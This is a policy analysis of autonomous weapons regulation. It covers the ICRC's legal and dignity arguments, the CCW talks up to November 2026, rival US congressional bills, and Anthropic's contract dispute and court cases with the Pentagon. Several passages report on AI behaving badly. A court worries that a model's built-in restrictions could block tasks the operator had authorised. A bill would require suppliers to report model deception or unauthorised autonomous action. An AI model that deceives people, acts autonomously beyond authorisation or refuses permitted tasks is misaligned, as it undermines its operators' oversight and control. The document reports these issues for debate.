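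The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, makes a more practical version of the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Because the user doesn't choose the specific target (ICRC, 2021), every strike the weapon might make has to be lawful, anywhere in the area where it operates and for as long as it is active.

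An acceptable average level of civilian harm does not make every strike lawful. Suppose a search area contains 20 tanks, 19 in empty fields and one next to a clinic, where a strike would kill 40 patients. A commander might accept the average of two civilian deaths per tank, but the strike beside the clinic would still be unlawful. The ICRC lets a commander judge the military value of several strikes together when they serve one limited operation, such as destroying the radars that protect an air-defence site, but not merely because one weapon carried them all out.

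People are harder to classify than tanks, because their legal status can change within seconds. A civilian stealing rifles from an army base is a lawful target if the rifles are for the enemy, but not if the thief means to sell them for personal gain. Some states treat a white flag as a surrender, while others, including the United States, treat it as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it.

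Human operators sometimes recognise when a soldier is trying to surrender. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to give up. The crew understood him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines.

The best reply is that an attack can be lawful even if the weapon cannot reason about the law, because the commander can do that reasoning in advance by choosing a place and a type of target that leave little to judge. Technology also improves. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected to banning weapons on the basis of what machines could not do at the time. It gave the example of self-driving cars, whose sensors might help weapons avoid civilians. Today's software could probably learn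 to recognise raised hands. Human soldiers, who are often tired and frightened, also make terrible mistakes.

A commander can judge every likely strike beforehand when the target is a column of tanks in a desert. That is much harder when the targets are people, or trucks and buildings that become targets only while soldiers are using them. Better image recognition would reduce the errors, but the commander still couldn't know at launch what a stranger will be doing an hour later. The legal argument therefore supports strict limits on where these weapons operate and what they attack. It doesn't support a ban on all of them, and the ICRC doesn't ask for one.

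### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Suppose a loitering munition mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills 12 passengers. The commander set sensible limits and relied on good test results, the engineers met their specification, and the officials who approved the weapon had received an honest report. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, and nobody involved had any of these. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using a weapon in such circumstances is unjust, because a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for each death.

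The United States replied in a statement to the Geneva talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), that a "smart" weapon, like a "dumb" one, cannot break the law, so its users remain responsible. It had also argued that the technology could make it easier to investigate and report possible violations (United States, 2019). That is plausible, since a munition that transmits its sensor data would leave better evidence than a soldier's memory of a firefight.

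Accountability gaps also exist without autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. If every wrongful death in war had to lead to a conviction, very few weapons would be acceptable.

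Still, the investigators at Kunduz could identify the people who made each mistake, and the military could punish or retrain them. If a mistake comes from a gap in the training data, there may be no comparable person to identify. The American reply settles who is legally responsible, usually the commander, but not whether it is fair to blame a commander for an error they could not have foreseen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses this problem better than either side's slogans. It would bar a weapon from the battlefield until a particular person understood it well enough to accept the blame. The directive already requires training and named approvals, so the Pentagon could adopt such a rule without giving up autonomous weapons.

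### Is it wrong in itself to be killed by an algorithm?

The argument from dignity would still apply even if the software never made a mistake. In its 2021 position, the ICRC objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors, software and machine processes. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations (UN) expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine, which is neither moral nor mortal, should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, if a weapon kills a soldier because his outline matched a stored pattern, its users have treated him as an object, because nobody weighed his life or had a chance to spare him.

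Soldiers already kill people they never see, as when a gunner shells a grid square, and dying under artillery fire is not obviously more dignified than dying in a drone attack. This objection to the argument from dignity is stronger if autonomous weapons turn out to kill fewer civilians, because insisting on a human decision would then cause some people to die so that others could die in a more dignified way.

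That objection is very hard to answer if the saving in lives is real. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that somebody at least decided to shell those particular people, but that shows them little respect. Applied consistently, the argument would also ban drones that hunt tanks as well as those that hunt soldiers on foot, because a tank-hunting drone kills a crew whom nobody has considered. Few governments would agree to that. The ICRC's 2026 paper left ethical concerns outside its scope and based its proposed ban on the difficulty of telling who is a lawful target, which is a stronger argument.

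### What the Red Cross would ban and restrict

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons is almost the same as the Pentagon's, except that it includes mines. It excludes decision-support software and weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target someone has already chosen.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. These would probably include weapons that keep learning after launch and swarms whose members interact in unforeseeable ways. The second is weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

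The treaty would allow all other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and not a hotel with soldiers in it. It would limit how long each weapon operates, how far it ranges and how many strikes it makes, and would confine it to places with no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. If that is impossible, the weapon would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

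According to the ICRC, militaries already work largely within these limits. They mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians, and nearly always with an operator watching. States would therefore give up little by agreeing to them now.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Defense One (2021) that if the recommendations caught on, the debate would shift to what terms such as "unpredictable" mean. The 2026 wording helps a bit by naming understanding, prediction and explanation, but "sufficiently" leaves nearly as much room for interpretation as "appropriate" does in the directive.

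Two weapons show how far the proposal departs from US policy. The first is the radar-hunting munition that the Air Force would have to put through senior review. The ICRC would probably allow it, since military radars are military by nature and a fixed list of radar signals makes the weapon fairly predictable. Its users would need a radio link to call it off or, beyond radio range, a reliable self-destruct mechanism, and they could use it only where there are no civilians. The directive lets a commander accept some risk to a town inside the search area, whereas the ICRC would keep towns out of that area. This restriction would be a serious military disadvantage because air defences often protect cities.

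The second is a group of small drones that search 500 metres of enemy trench for 15 minutes and attack anyone carrying a rifle. The directive would also allow it if it passed senior review. It might satisfy all the ICRC's restrictions on place, time and supervision, but the ICRC would still ban it because the drones might not recognise that a soldier is surrendering, or is unconscious with a rifle still in hand.

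An army may shell a trench even though shells kill wounded soldiers too, so an opponent could fairly ask why it may not send in the drones. Unlike a shell, a drone singles out the wounded man and dives at him. The ICRC warns that if many drones do this at once, the attack may in some circumstances amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law has long forbidden. A permanent ban is most open to challenge on this point, because software that could reliably spare the wounded would weaken the argument.

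### Why the United States rejects the term and the ban

American diplomats say that "human control" distracts from the real task of making weapons carry out their users' intentions. They argue that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Their fullest statement of this argument is *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a US working paper for the Geneva talks that described five ways autonomy could protect civilians.

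Weapons can destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer useful, as some anti-aircraft shells do so that they don't fall on people below. AI can search hours of drone video for civilians whom analysts would have missed. Software can estimate the damage from a planned strike in minutes instead of hours or days, so planners can check more often and choose a better angle or a smaller bomb. Automatic targeting can make weapons more accurate. Robots can scout ahead of troops and defences can shoot down incoming shells, which gives soldiers more time before they have to fire back.

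The diplomats' most vivid example of accuracy was the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years with hundreds of sorties before a handful of new laser-guided bombs destroyed it. They also mentioned the DAGR, a missile then under development, whose 10-pound warhead was meant to land within a metre of its target. They concluded that states should encourage such innovation rather than "stigmatize or ban" it.

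The benefits are real, but most of them don't require a weapon that selects its own targets. Decision-support software can search video and estimate damage, and the ICRC's proposal doesn't cover such software. At Thanh Hoa, airmen aimed the laser that guided the bombs. Systems that shoot down shells do choose their own targets, but the ICRC's restrictions would still allow most of them. The ICRC also wants autonomous weapons to be able to destroy or disable themselves if nobody can intervene.

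The example that best supports the American case is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases submunitions whose sensors find and attack individual armoured vehicles. It can replace a weapon that scatters explosives over a whole field. But some of its submunitions failed to explode or disarm themselves when the Saudi-led coalition used it in Yemen. None of the American examples shows that letting a weapon select human targets spares civilians.

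### American diplomacy before 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The United States has taken part in the talks since the beginning and has consistently resisted new law. In a 2017 working paper, it called the existing law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. At a 2020 session, it argued that "form must follow function", meaning that states should work out the substance before deciding whether to write a treaty (*Agenda item 5(e)*, 2020). This is a sensible way to negotiate, but it also allowed the talks to continue for years without reaching the question of a treaty. In 2024 the United States told the UN that the expert group in Geneva,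 where an American objection is enough to stop a treaty, was still the best place to make progress.

In 2023 the United States put forward an alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, including some that had no comparable policy of their own. Endorsing countries commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing, training, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration applies to military AI in general, not only weapons. But it isn't legally binding, has no means of checking compliance, and doesn't rule out any weapon. In effect, it offers other countries much of the directive's approach without its power to delay a particular programme.

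### The decision of November 2026

The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. These conferences take place every five years, so supporters of a treaty saw this one as their best chance. The expert group had already drafted "elements for an instrument". *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

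Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing law is enough. Russia also objected to the agenda and wanted to limit the European Union and other observers to a single session at the end of the week. Such procedural disputes forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings.

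The United States countered with a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group has two years to write an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the group's mandate is to "develop" the text instead, according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. One diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

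Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the way to a binding agreement was still open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both are right. The United States got neither the longer timetable it wanted nor a guarantee that the text would be nonbinding. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and none of the three main opponents has shown any sign of accepting binding law.

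The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no state can block its resolutions, but they aren't binding. The United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4 and mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. It voted against the Assembly's late 2025 resolution, which called for faster work towards a treaty. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiations on an instrument, A News reports.

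### Would a treaty without the great powers matter?

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the Geneva talks, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States joined neither treaty. The advocacy group Article 36 expects a ban to stigmatise autonomous weapons and so discourage even states that do not join. The ICRC credits the mine treaty with a vast fall in the number of victims, and adds that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon. It cites a type of exploding bullet that states renounced in 1868 and blinding lasers, which they banned in 1995.

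Neither example is very encouraging. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but many now expect autonomy to decide battles. Fear of Russia led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to decide in 2025 to leave the mine treaty. The ICRC concedes that military powers are reluctant to give up a weapon before their likely enemies do.

Checking compliance would be even harder. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a semi-autonomous drone may differ from an autonomous one only in a software setting. A treaty could require states to record who selected each target, but inspectors would need access to secret military data to check those records.

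Even so, a treaty could influence which weapons American allies buy and what their forces may do in joint operations. It would also give officers a clear rule, such as never launching an autonomous weapon that targets people. A ban on such weapons is the part of a treaty most worth pursuing, because few armies openly depend on them yet and there is little evidence of their benefits.

### The same standard for nuclear weapons?

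The treaty's supporters say little about AI in nuclear command. The convention covers only conventional weapons, and the ICRC's proposal excludes software that advises people, a category that includes most nuclear uses of AI. Many supporters also want to abolish nuclear weapons, so they think a promise to keep a human in charge of launching them does not address the main problem.

The nuclear rule nevertheless resembles what Article 36 asked for in 2013. Nuclear weapons can be used only if the president orders it, and that order is a positive action by a person who is clearly accountable for it. In 2022 the United States also promised to keep humans involved in informing the decision, which partly matches Article 36's demand for adequate information.

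The United States has accepted a person's decision as a fixed requirement for using nuclear weapons, but not the conditions that are supposed to make that person's control meaningful. A president who has ten minutes and a list of options knows much less about the targets than Article 36 would require. One order can launch hundreds of warheads at as many targets, so the president doesn't consider each attack individually. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile, and no nuclear strike on a city could meet the ICRC's condition that civilians be absent.

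American officials reject the word "control" in Geneva but have used it for nuclear weapons. The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 affirmed the need for "human control" over the decision to use them. The first draft of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, also called on states to keep human control in nuclear decisions, though the final version that November dropped the clause. The objection to "control" is therefore more about practicality than meaning. A president may never have to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but a brigade at war may approve hundreds of strikes a day, and careful human control over each would take far more people and time.

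## The case for limits fixed in US law or in suppliers' contracts

The United States could limit its own autonomous weapons without waiting for a treaty. Congress could pass a law, and the companies that supply the Pentagon's AI could refuse to sell it for certain uses. Most people who favour such limits accept that the military will use autonomous weapons. They object to leaving the rules in a directive that Pentagon officials can rewrite on their own authority. President Trump told officials to rewrite it in June 2026.

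### What the Pentagon must already tell Congress

Congress sets military policy each year in a defence authorisation act. Recent acts have required the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons but have not limited them. The act for 2024 gives the Pentagon 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09 to tell the defence committees what it changed and why. The act for 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

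*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires faster notice of waivers of the directive. The Pentagon must tell the committees about a waiver within 30 days of issuing it, describe the weapon, give the reason and estimate how long the waiver will last. Congress also added legal reviews to the subjects of the annual report.

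Congress is told only after the decision. If the deputy secretary waived senior review on 1 March, troops could use the weapon the next day and the committees might not hear of it until 31 March. They could then hold hearings or try to cut off funding, but the public might learn little, because the Pentagon can put the details in a classified annex. The reporting duties also depend on the directive. If a new version abolished senior review, there would be no more waivers to report. Congress would learn of the change within a month but have no say in it.

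### The Senate committee's rules

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the 2027 act by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense. The Republican majority accepted rules on autonomous weapons that largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced in the Senate two days earlier. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), from Coons's office, presents the bill as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards.

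According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Coons and Reed had tried to define the appropriate level by sorting weapons into two groups. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life or safety if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate or high risk. These levels rank the danger but don't specify what a person must know or decide at each level, so officials would keep nearly all the discretion they have now. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the committee would also ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but a ban that relies on an undefined phrase is hard to enforce.

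The committee's rules on intervention are much firmer. Operators must be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about what it is doing, intervene or stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The directive lets a weapon search beyond radio range with nobody watching if it has passed senior review. Read literally, the committee's text would ban the Air Force's hypothetical radar-hunting munition unless it kept a link to an operator all the way to the target.

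The Coons–Reed bill would let the defence secretary exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the defence committees, and the exemption would stand if none of them objected within 30 days. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983, in INS v. Chadha, that Congress can't overrule the executive without passing a law. The secretary could therefore probably ignore a committee's objection, though doing so would cause some political damage.

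The Pentagon would also have to keep records of the data and logic each system used to select targets. After a strike on a bus, investigators could see what the camera recorded and how the software labelled it. They might not learn why it chose that label, because image-recognition software often produces only a label and a confidence score, without reasoning a person could follow. An incident repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because engineers can learn from them before anyone dies, for example when a drone locks on to an ambulance and then loses it.

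The committee would write the directive's review procedure into law. It would also make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that systems work against enemies who adapt, although the administration wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The Coons–Reed bill would change who reviews the weapons. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify each one, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The directive requires the policy chief's approval at both stages, but the bill would give the policy chief no vote. However, a verification would expire after three years, and many weapons that the Pentagon had exempted from senior review would have to go through the new one. The bill is looser than the directive on legal reviews. The under secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review if the military was using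 the weapon in a real conflict, whereas the directive's waiver doesn't cover legal reviews.

For nuclear weapons, the committee proposes a flat ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought the same ban in 2023. The committee's ban would be the first binding statutory rule on the subject, since section 1638 uses only the non-binding "should not". But like the Biden–Xi statement, it covers only the decision, so it would not stop software from replacing the warning officers.

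### The House text and the rival bills

The House bill would cover more of the kill chain but give fewer instructions. It would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That includes operational planning, choosing targets and "weaponeering", which means deciding which weapon to use on a target and how. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said planners once asked software how to strike a given target, and now they also ask it which targets to strike. In conventional planning, many people with different expertise check each other, but he thinks it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

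The House version comes close to what Bondar and Mande of CSIS asked for when they argued that targeting software deserves the same scrutiny as the drones it commands. The Coons–Reed bill also requires review of "artificial intelligence capabilities", but it exempts autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so its effect on planning software is less clear. The House version is weaker in leaving the substance to the Pentagon, because an administration that dislikes limits could comply with only general statements. A final act that applied the Senate's requirements to the House's wider list of systems would be stronger than either version.

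In July, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Republican, offered a separate House bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. This requirement is weak because oversight alone would satisfy it, and an operator with a stop button provides oversight. A much stricter clause would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. A drone that finds and dives on a truck by itself could hardly meet that rule. Missile defences would be exempt.

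Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wants the military to adopt AI quickly, with only three uses banned. Her *AI Guardrails Act* would ban using AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, mass surveillance at home, and lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement". The explanation of the last ban is less strict than its name, because it requires only that people set the parameters for lethal force. A commander who draws a rectangle on a map and tells a drone to attack tanks inside it would meet that requirement.

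The strictest proposal is Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would forbid the Pentagon to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with a short list of exceptions. These include non-lethal jamming, systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles, and supervised systems that target equipment to defend crewed platforms and bases against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the Pentagon exempted defences for uncrewed boats and drones from senior review, but they are not on the bill's general list of exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are on the list, but under conditions that include a certification to Congress 30 days before fielding. As drafted, the bill might require the Pentagon to certify each new fire-and-forget missile, which Gillibrand probably did not intend.

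For any other autonomous weapon, the defence secretary would need an act of Congress. For the radar-hunting munition, the request would have to explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, and set limits on place, time and type of target. The general counsel would have to certify that the intended use was lawful. Each committee would have 20 days to act on a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, after which the resolution would proceed without committee action. Senators could debate for no more than ten hours and could not amend it. Approval would last three years.

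That procedure is workable for a few important weapons, and it would put elected representatives on record. It would be much less workable for drones whose makers change the software every few weeks, since each substantial change of mission might need a new vote.

Gillibrand's bill would bar AI from carrying out a nuclear launch, and it is also the only one of these that would bar AI from selecting nuclear targets. This would stop software from narrowing a president's list of strike options, a use the Senate committee's text permits. The legal definition of AI that the bill uses includes many programs that make recommendations, so the ban could also cover planning tools that Strategic Command already relies on. It would not cover early-warning software, because identifying an attack involves neither selecting targets nor carrying out a launch.

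| Proposal | Weapons that select their own targets | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text | Permits them with supervision, testing and records | Bans AI from deciding to launch |
| House bill | Tells the Pentagon to revise the directive and extend it to planning and targeting software | No comparable ban reported |
| Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs | Requires human oversight or approval, with non-AI checks of targets for five years | No separate rule reported |
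| Slotkin | Requires people to set the parameters | Bans AI from launch and detonation |
| Gillibrand | Bans them apart from listed defences and weapons Congress approves | Bans AI from target selection and from carrying out a launch |

### Where the 2027 act stands

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House passed its version on 22 July, mostly along party lines, by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the committee's bill, which contained autonomous weapons rules written by two of their own leaders. They objected to the war and to the size of the budget. The vote to start debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

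Staff from the two chambers began working on a compromise in September. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards combining the defence act with the stopgap funding the government needs by 11 December. He said the text could be out that weekend (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Some appropriations leaders oppose combining the two, and Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that some key lawmakers fear the act could fail for the first time in decades. Until negotiators publish their text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the committee's rules on autonomous weapons have survived.

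Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, but Reed and Coons, the senior Democrats on the relevant panels, would be in line to chair those panels and could start again from a stronger position. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) forecasts a change of priorities on the defence committees and reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so a question like the one Senator Gallego sent to Hegseth in June would be harder to ignore. Passing a stricter law would be more difficult, because Trump could veto it, as he vetoed the 2021 defence act, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress overrode the 2021 veto, but that bill had wide Republican support.

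### Anthropic's two refusals

While Congress was drafting legislation, one supplier tried to set limits by contract. The Pentagon began using Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models.

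The two refusals had different grounds. In a public statement in February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He objected to mass surveillance on grounds of liberty, arguing that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble a picture of a person's life from data that the government can legally buy.

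The disagreement about weapons was therefore narrower than the public argument suggested. Amodei did not object to semi-autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon said it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But each side refused to let the other decide when AI might be used for such weapons.

At the end of February, Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth sent notices under two procurement laws designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to firms it suspects of exposing it to foreign sabotage or spying. As well as ending a contract, the label barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

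### What the courts have decided

Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court. It has won one case and, so far, lost the other. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law. She found that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it, and had no clear basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

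On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. Anthropic had said that it builds restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might use that power to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

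Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a supplier for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a copy of an American news report.

Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a hidden flaw poses a danger that a restriction written into the contract does not. The majority was right that a commander is in trouble if software does not carry out an order during an operation, whatever the supplier's motives, but the Pentagon could avoid that problem by buying from someone else. Under the majority's reading, any supplier that enforces a usage limit in its software risks losing its other defence customers.

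Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had emerged by early December, so the appeals court's ruling and Lin's both stand.

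### The question about a missile

The Washington Post reported in February that a discussion of a hypothetical missile attack had soured the talks. The Pentagon said Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile heading for the United States. An official said Amodei had replied that the Pentagon could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

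The two versions of Amodei's answer can't both be right, and no public record shows which is. The hypothetical was a poor test of the disputed terms. Shooting down a missile is a defensive use against a target with nobody aboard, which even the strict bills in Congress would largely permit, and it doesn't involve launching a nuclear weapon. But the hypothetical does show why officials dislike case-by-case permission, since no commander wants to spend any of a warhead's half-hour flight asking a company what its contract means.

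### What other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the move against Anthropic, and accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes. According to the passages OpenAI published, the Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause resembles Anthropic's limit but adds little to the Pentagon's own rules, because Directive 3000.09 requires only appropriate human judgment.

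Two other terms gave OpenAI better protection. The contract cites the January 2023 edition of the directive, and the company said this kept that edition's standards in place even if the Pentagon later loosened them. OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, and not on the drones. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a data centre, so this technical limit may matter more than the legal wording. The limit would not stop a model in the cloud from recommending targets to people who approve them.

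Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified systems. In the spring, Google agreed to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, according to press reports. Its contract reportedly says that the models are not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no power to veto a lawful decision. Once competitors had accepted such terms, the Pentagon could replace Claude. A single company's refusal can delay a military use and draw attention to it, but will rarely prevent it.

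### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon replies that elected officials and the commanders who answer to them, not companies, should decide how the military fights. This is a strong argument against relying on suppliers. Amodei is unelected, and Anthropic's directors could change the company's policy at any time without public debate. Suppliers often cannot see how their products are used in classified work. Different companies would also set different limits, so a commander might have to remember which model refuses which task.

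NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump signed in June, supports the Pentagon's side with a clause on terminating suppliers' contracts. Termination is a reasonable response to a supplier whose terms the government will not accept, because each side is free to leave the deal. Blacklisting is much harsher because it affects the company's business with other customers. An official who believes commanders should set the limits can support termination without supporting blacklisting.

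The Pentagon's argument also fails as an objection to legislation. Members of Congress are elected, and the Constitution gives them the power to make rules for the armed forces. If private companies should not decide whether a weapon may choose its own targets, that is a reason for Congress to decide. The directive currently leaves the question to appointed officials.

Contracts and statutes also cover different things. Anthropic's terms applied to a general-purpose language model, which is more likely to be used to sort intelligence or draft a target list than to steer a munition. Most weapons that recognise targets use smaller, specialised software that defence companies build themselves. Even if Anthropic had won every point, its terms would not have affected the radar-hunting munition or the tank-hunting drone, which can be limited only by a rule that binds the Pentagon itself.

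Gillibrand would use the law to strengthen contracts. Her bill would require suppliers of the most capable models to tell the Pentagon within seven days of discovering deception, unauthorised autonomous action or other seriously worrying behaviour that they had not already disclosed. Suppliers know their models' failings best, and the bill would give the Pentagon that knowledge without giving suppliers a veto over military operations.

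### Do statutes age too quickly?

The main objection to a statute is that the technology will change faster than Congress can amend the law. William Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he expected it would be hard to loosen the restrictions promptly as the technology improves. A rule that commanders must check targets against a non-AI source might save lives in 2027 but lead to more deaths in 2032 if the software were clearly better than the other source.

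The sponsors have anticipated this. The Beyer–Barrett–Jacobs requirement for non-AI checks would end after five years. According to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), a memo on the Coons–Reed bill describes its manual override requirement as lasting "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". An expiry date is simpler, because people can argue indefinitely about whether a system has reached a threshold. Congress also revisits military policy every year in the defence act, which gives it a regular chance to correct mistakes, although this year's trouble shows that it can miss that chance.

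The objection is strongest against detailed technical rules, such as a list of permitted sensors or a required test, which belong in a directive that engineers can revise. Congress could fix in law a few rules about who decides, such as the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons or a requirement for Pentagon approval before a weapon may select human targets.

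## Does the line between conventional and nuclear systems hold?

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons depends on a boundary that everyone can recognise. A nuclear launch, in which the president gives an order and crews carry it out, is easy to distinguish from approving a drone strike on a tank. Supporters of an absolute ban consider this clarity its main strength. They argue that the Pentagon can keep machines out of the nuclear launch decision however much autonomy it allows in conventional weapons.

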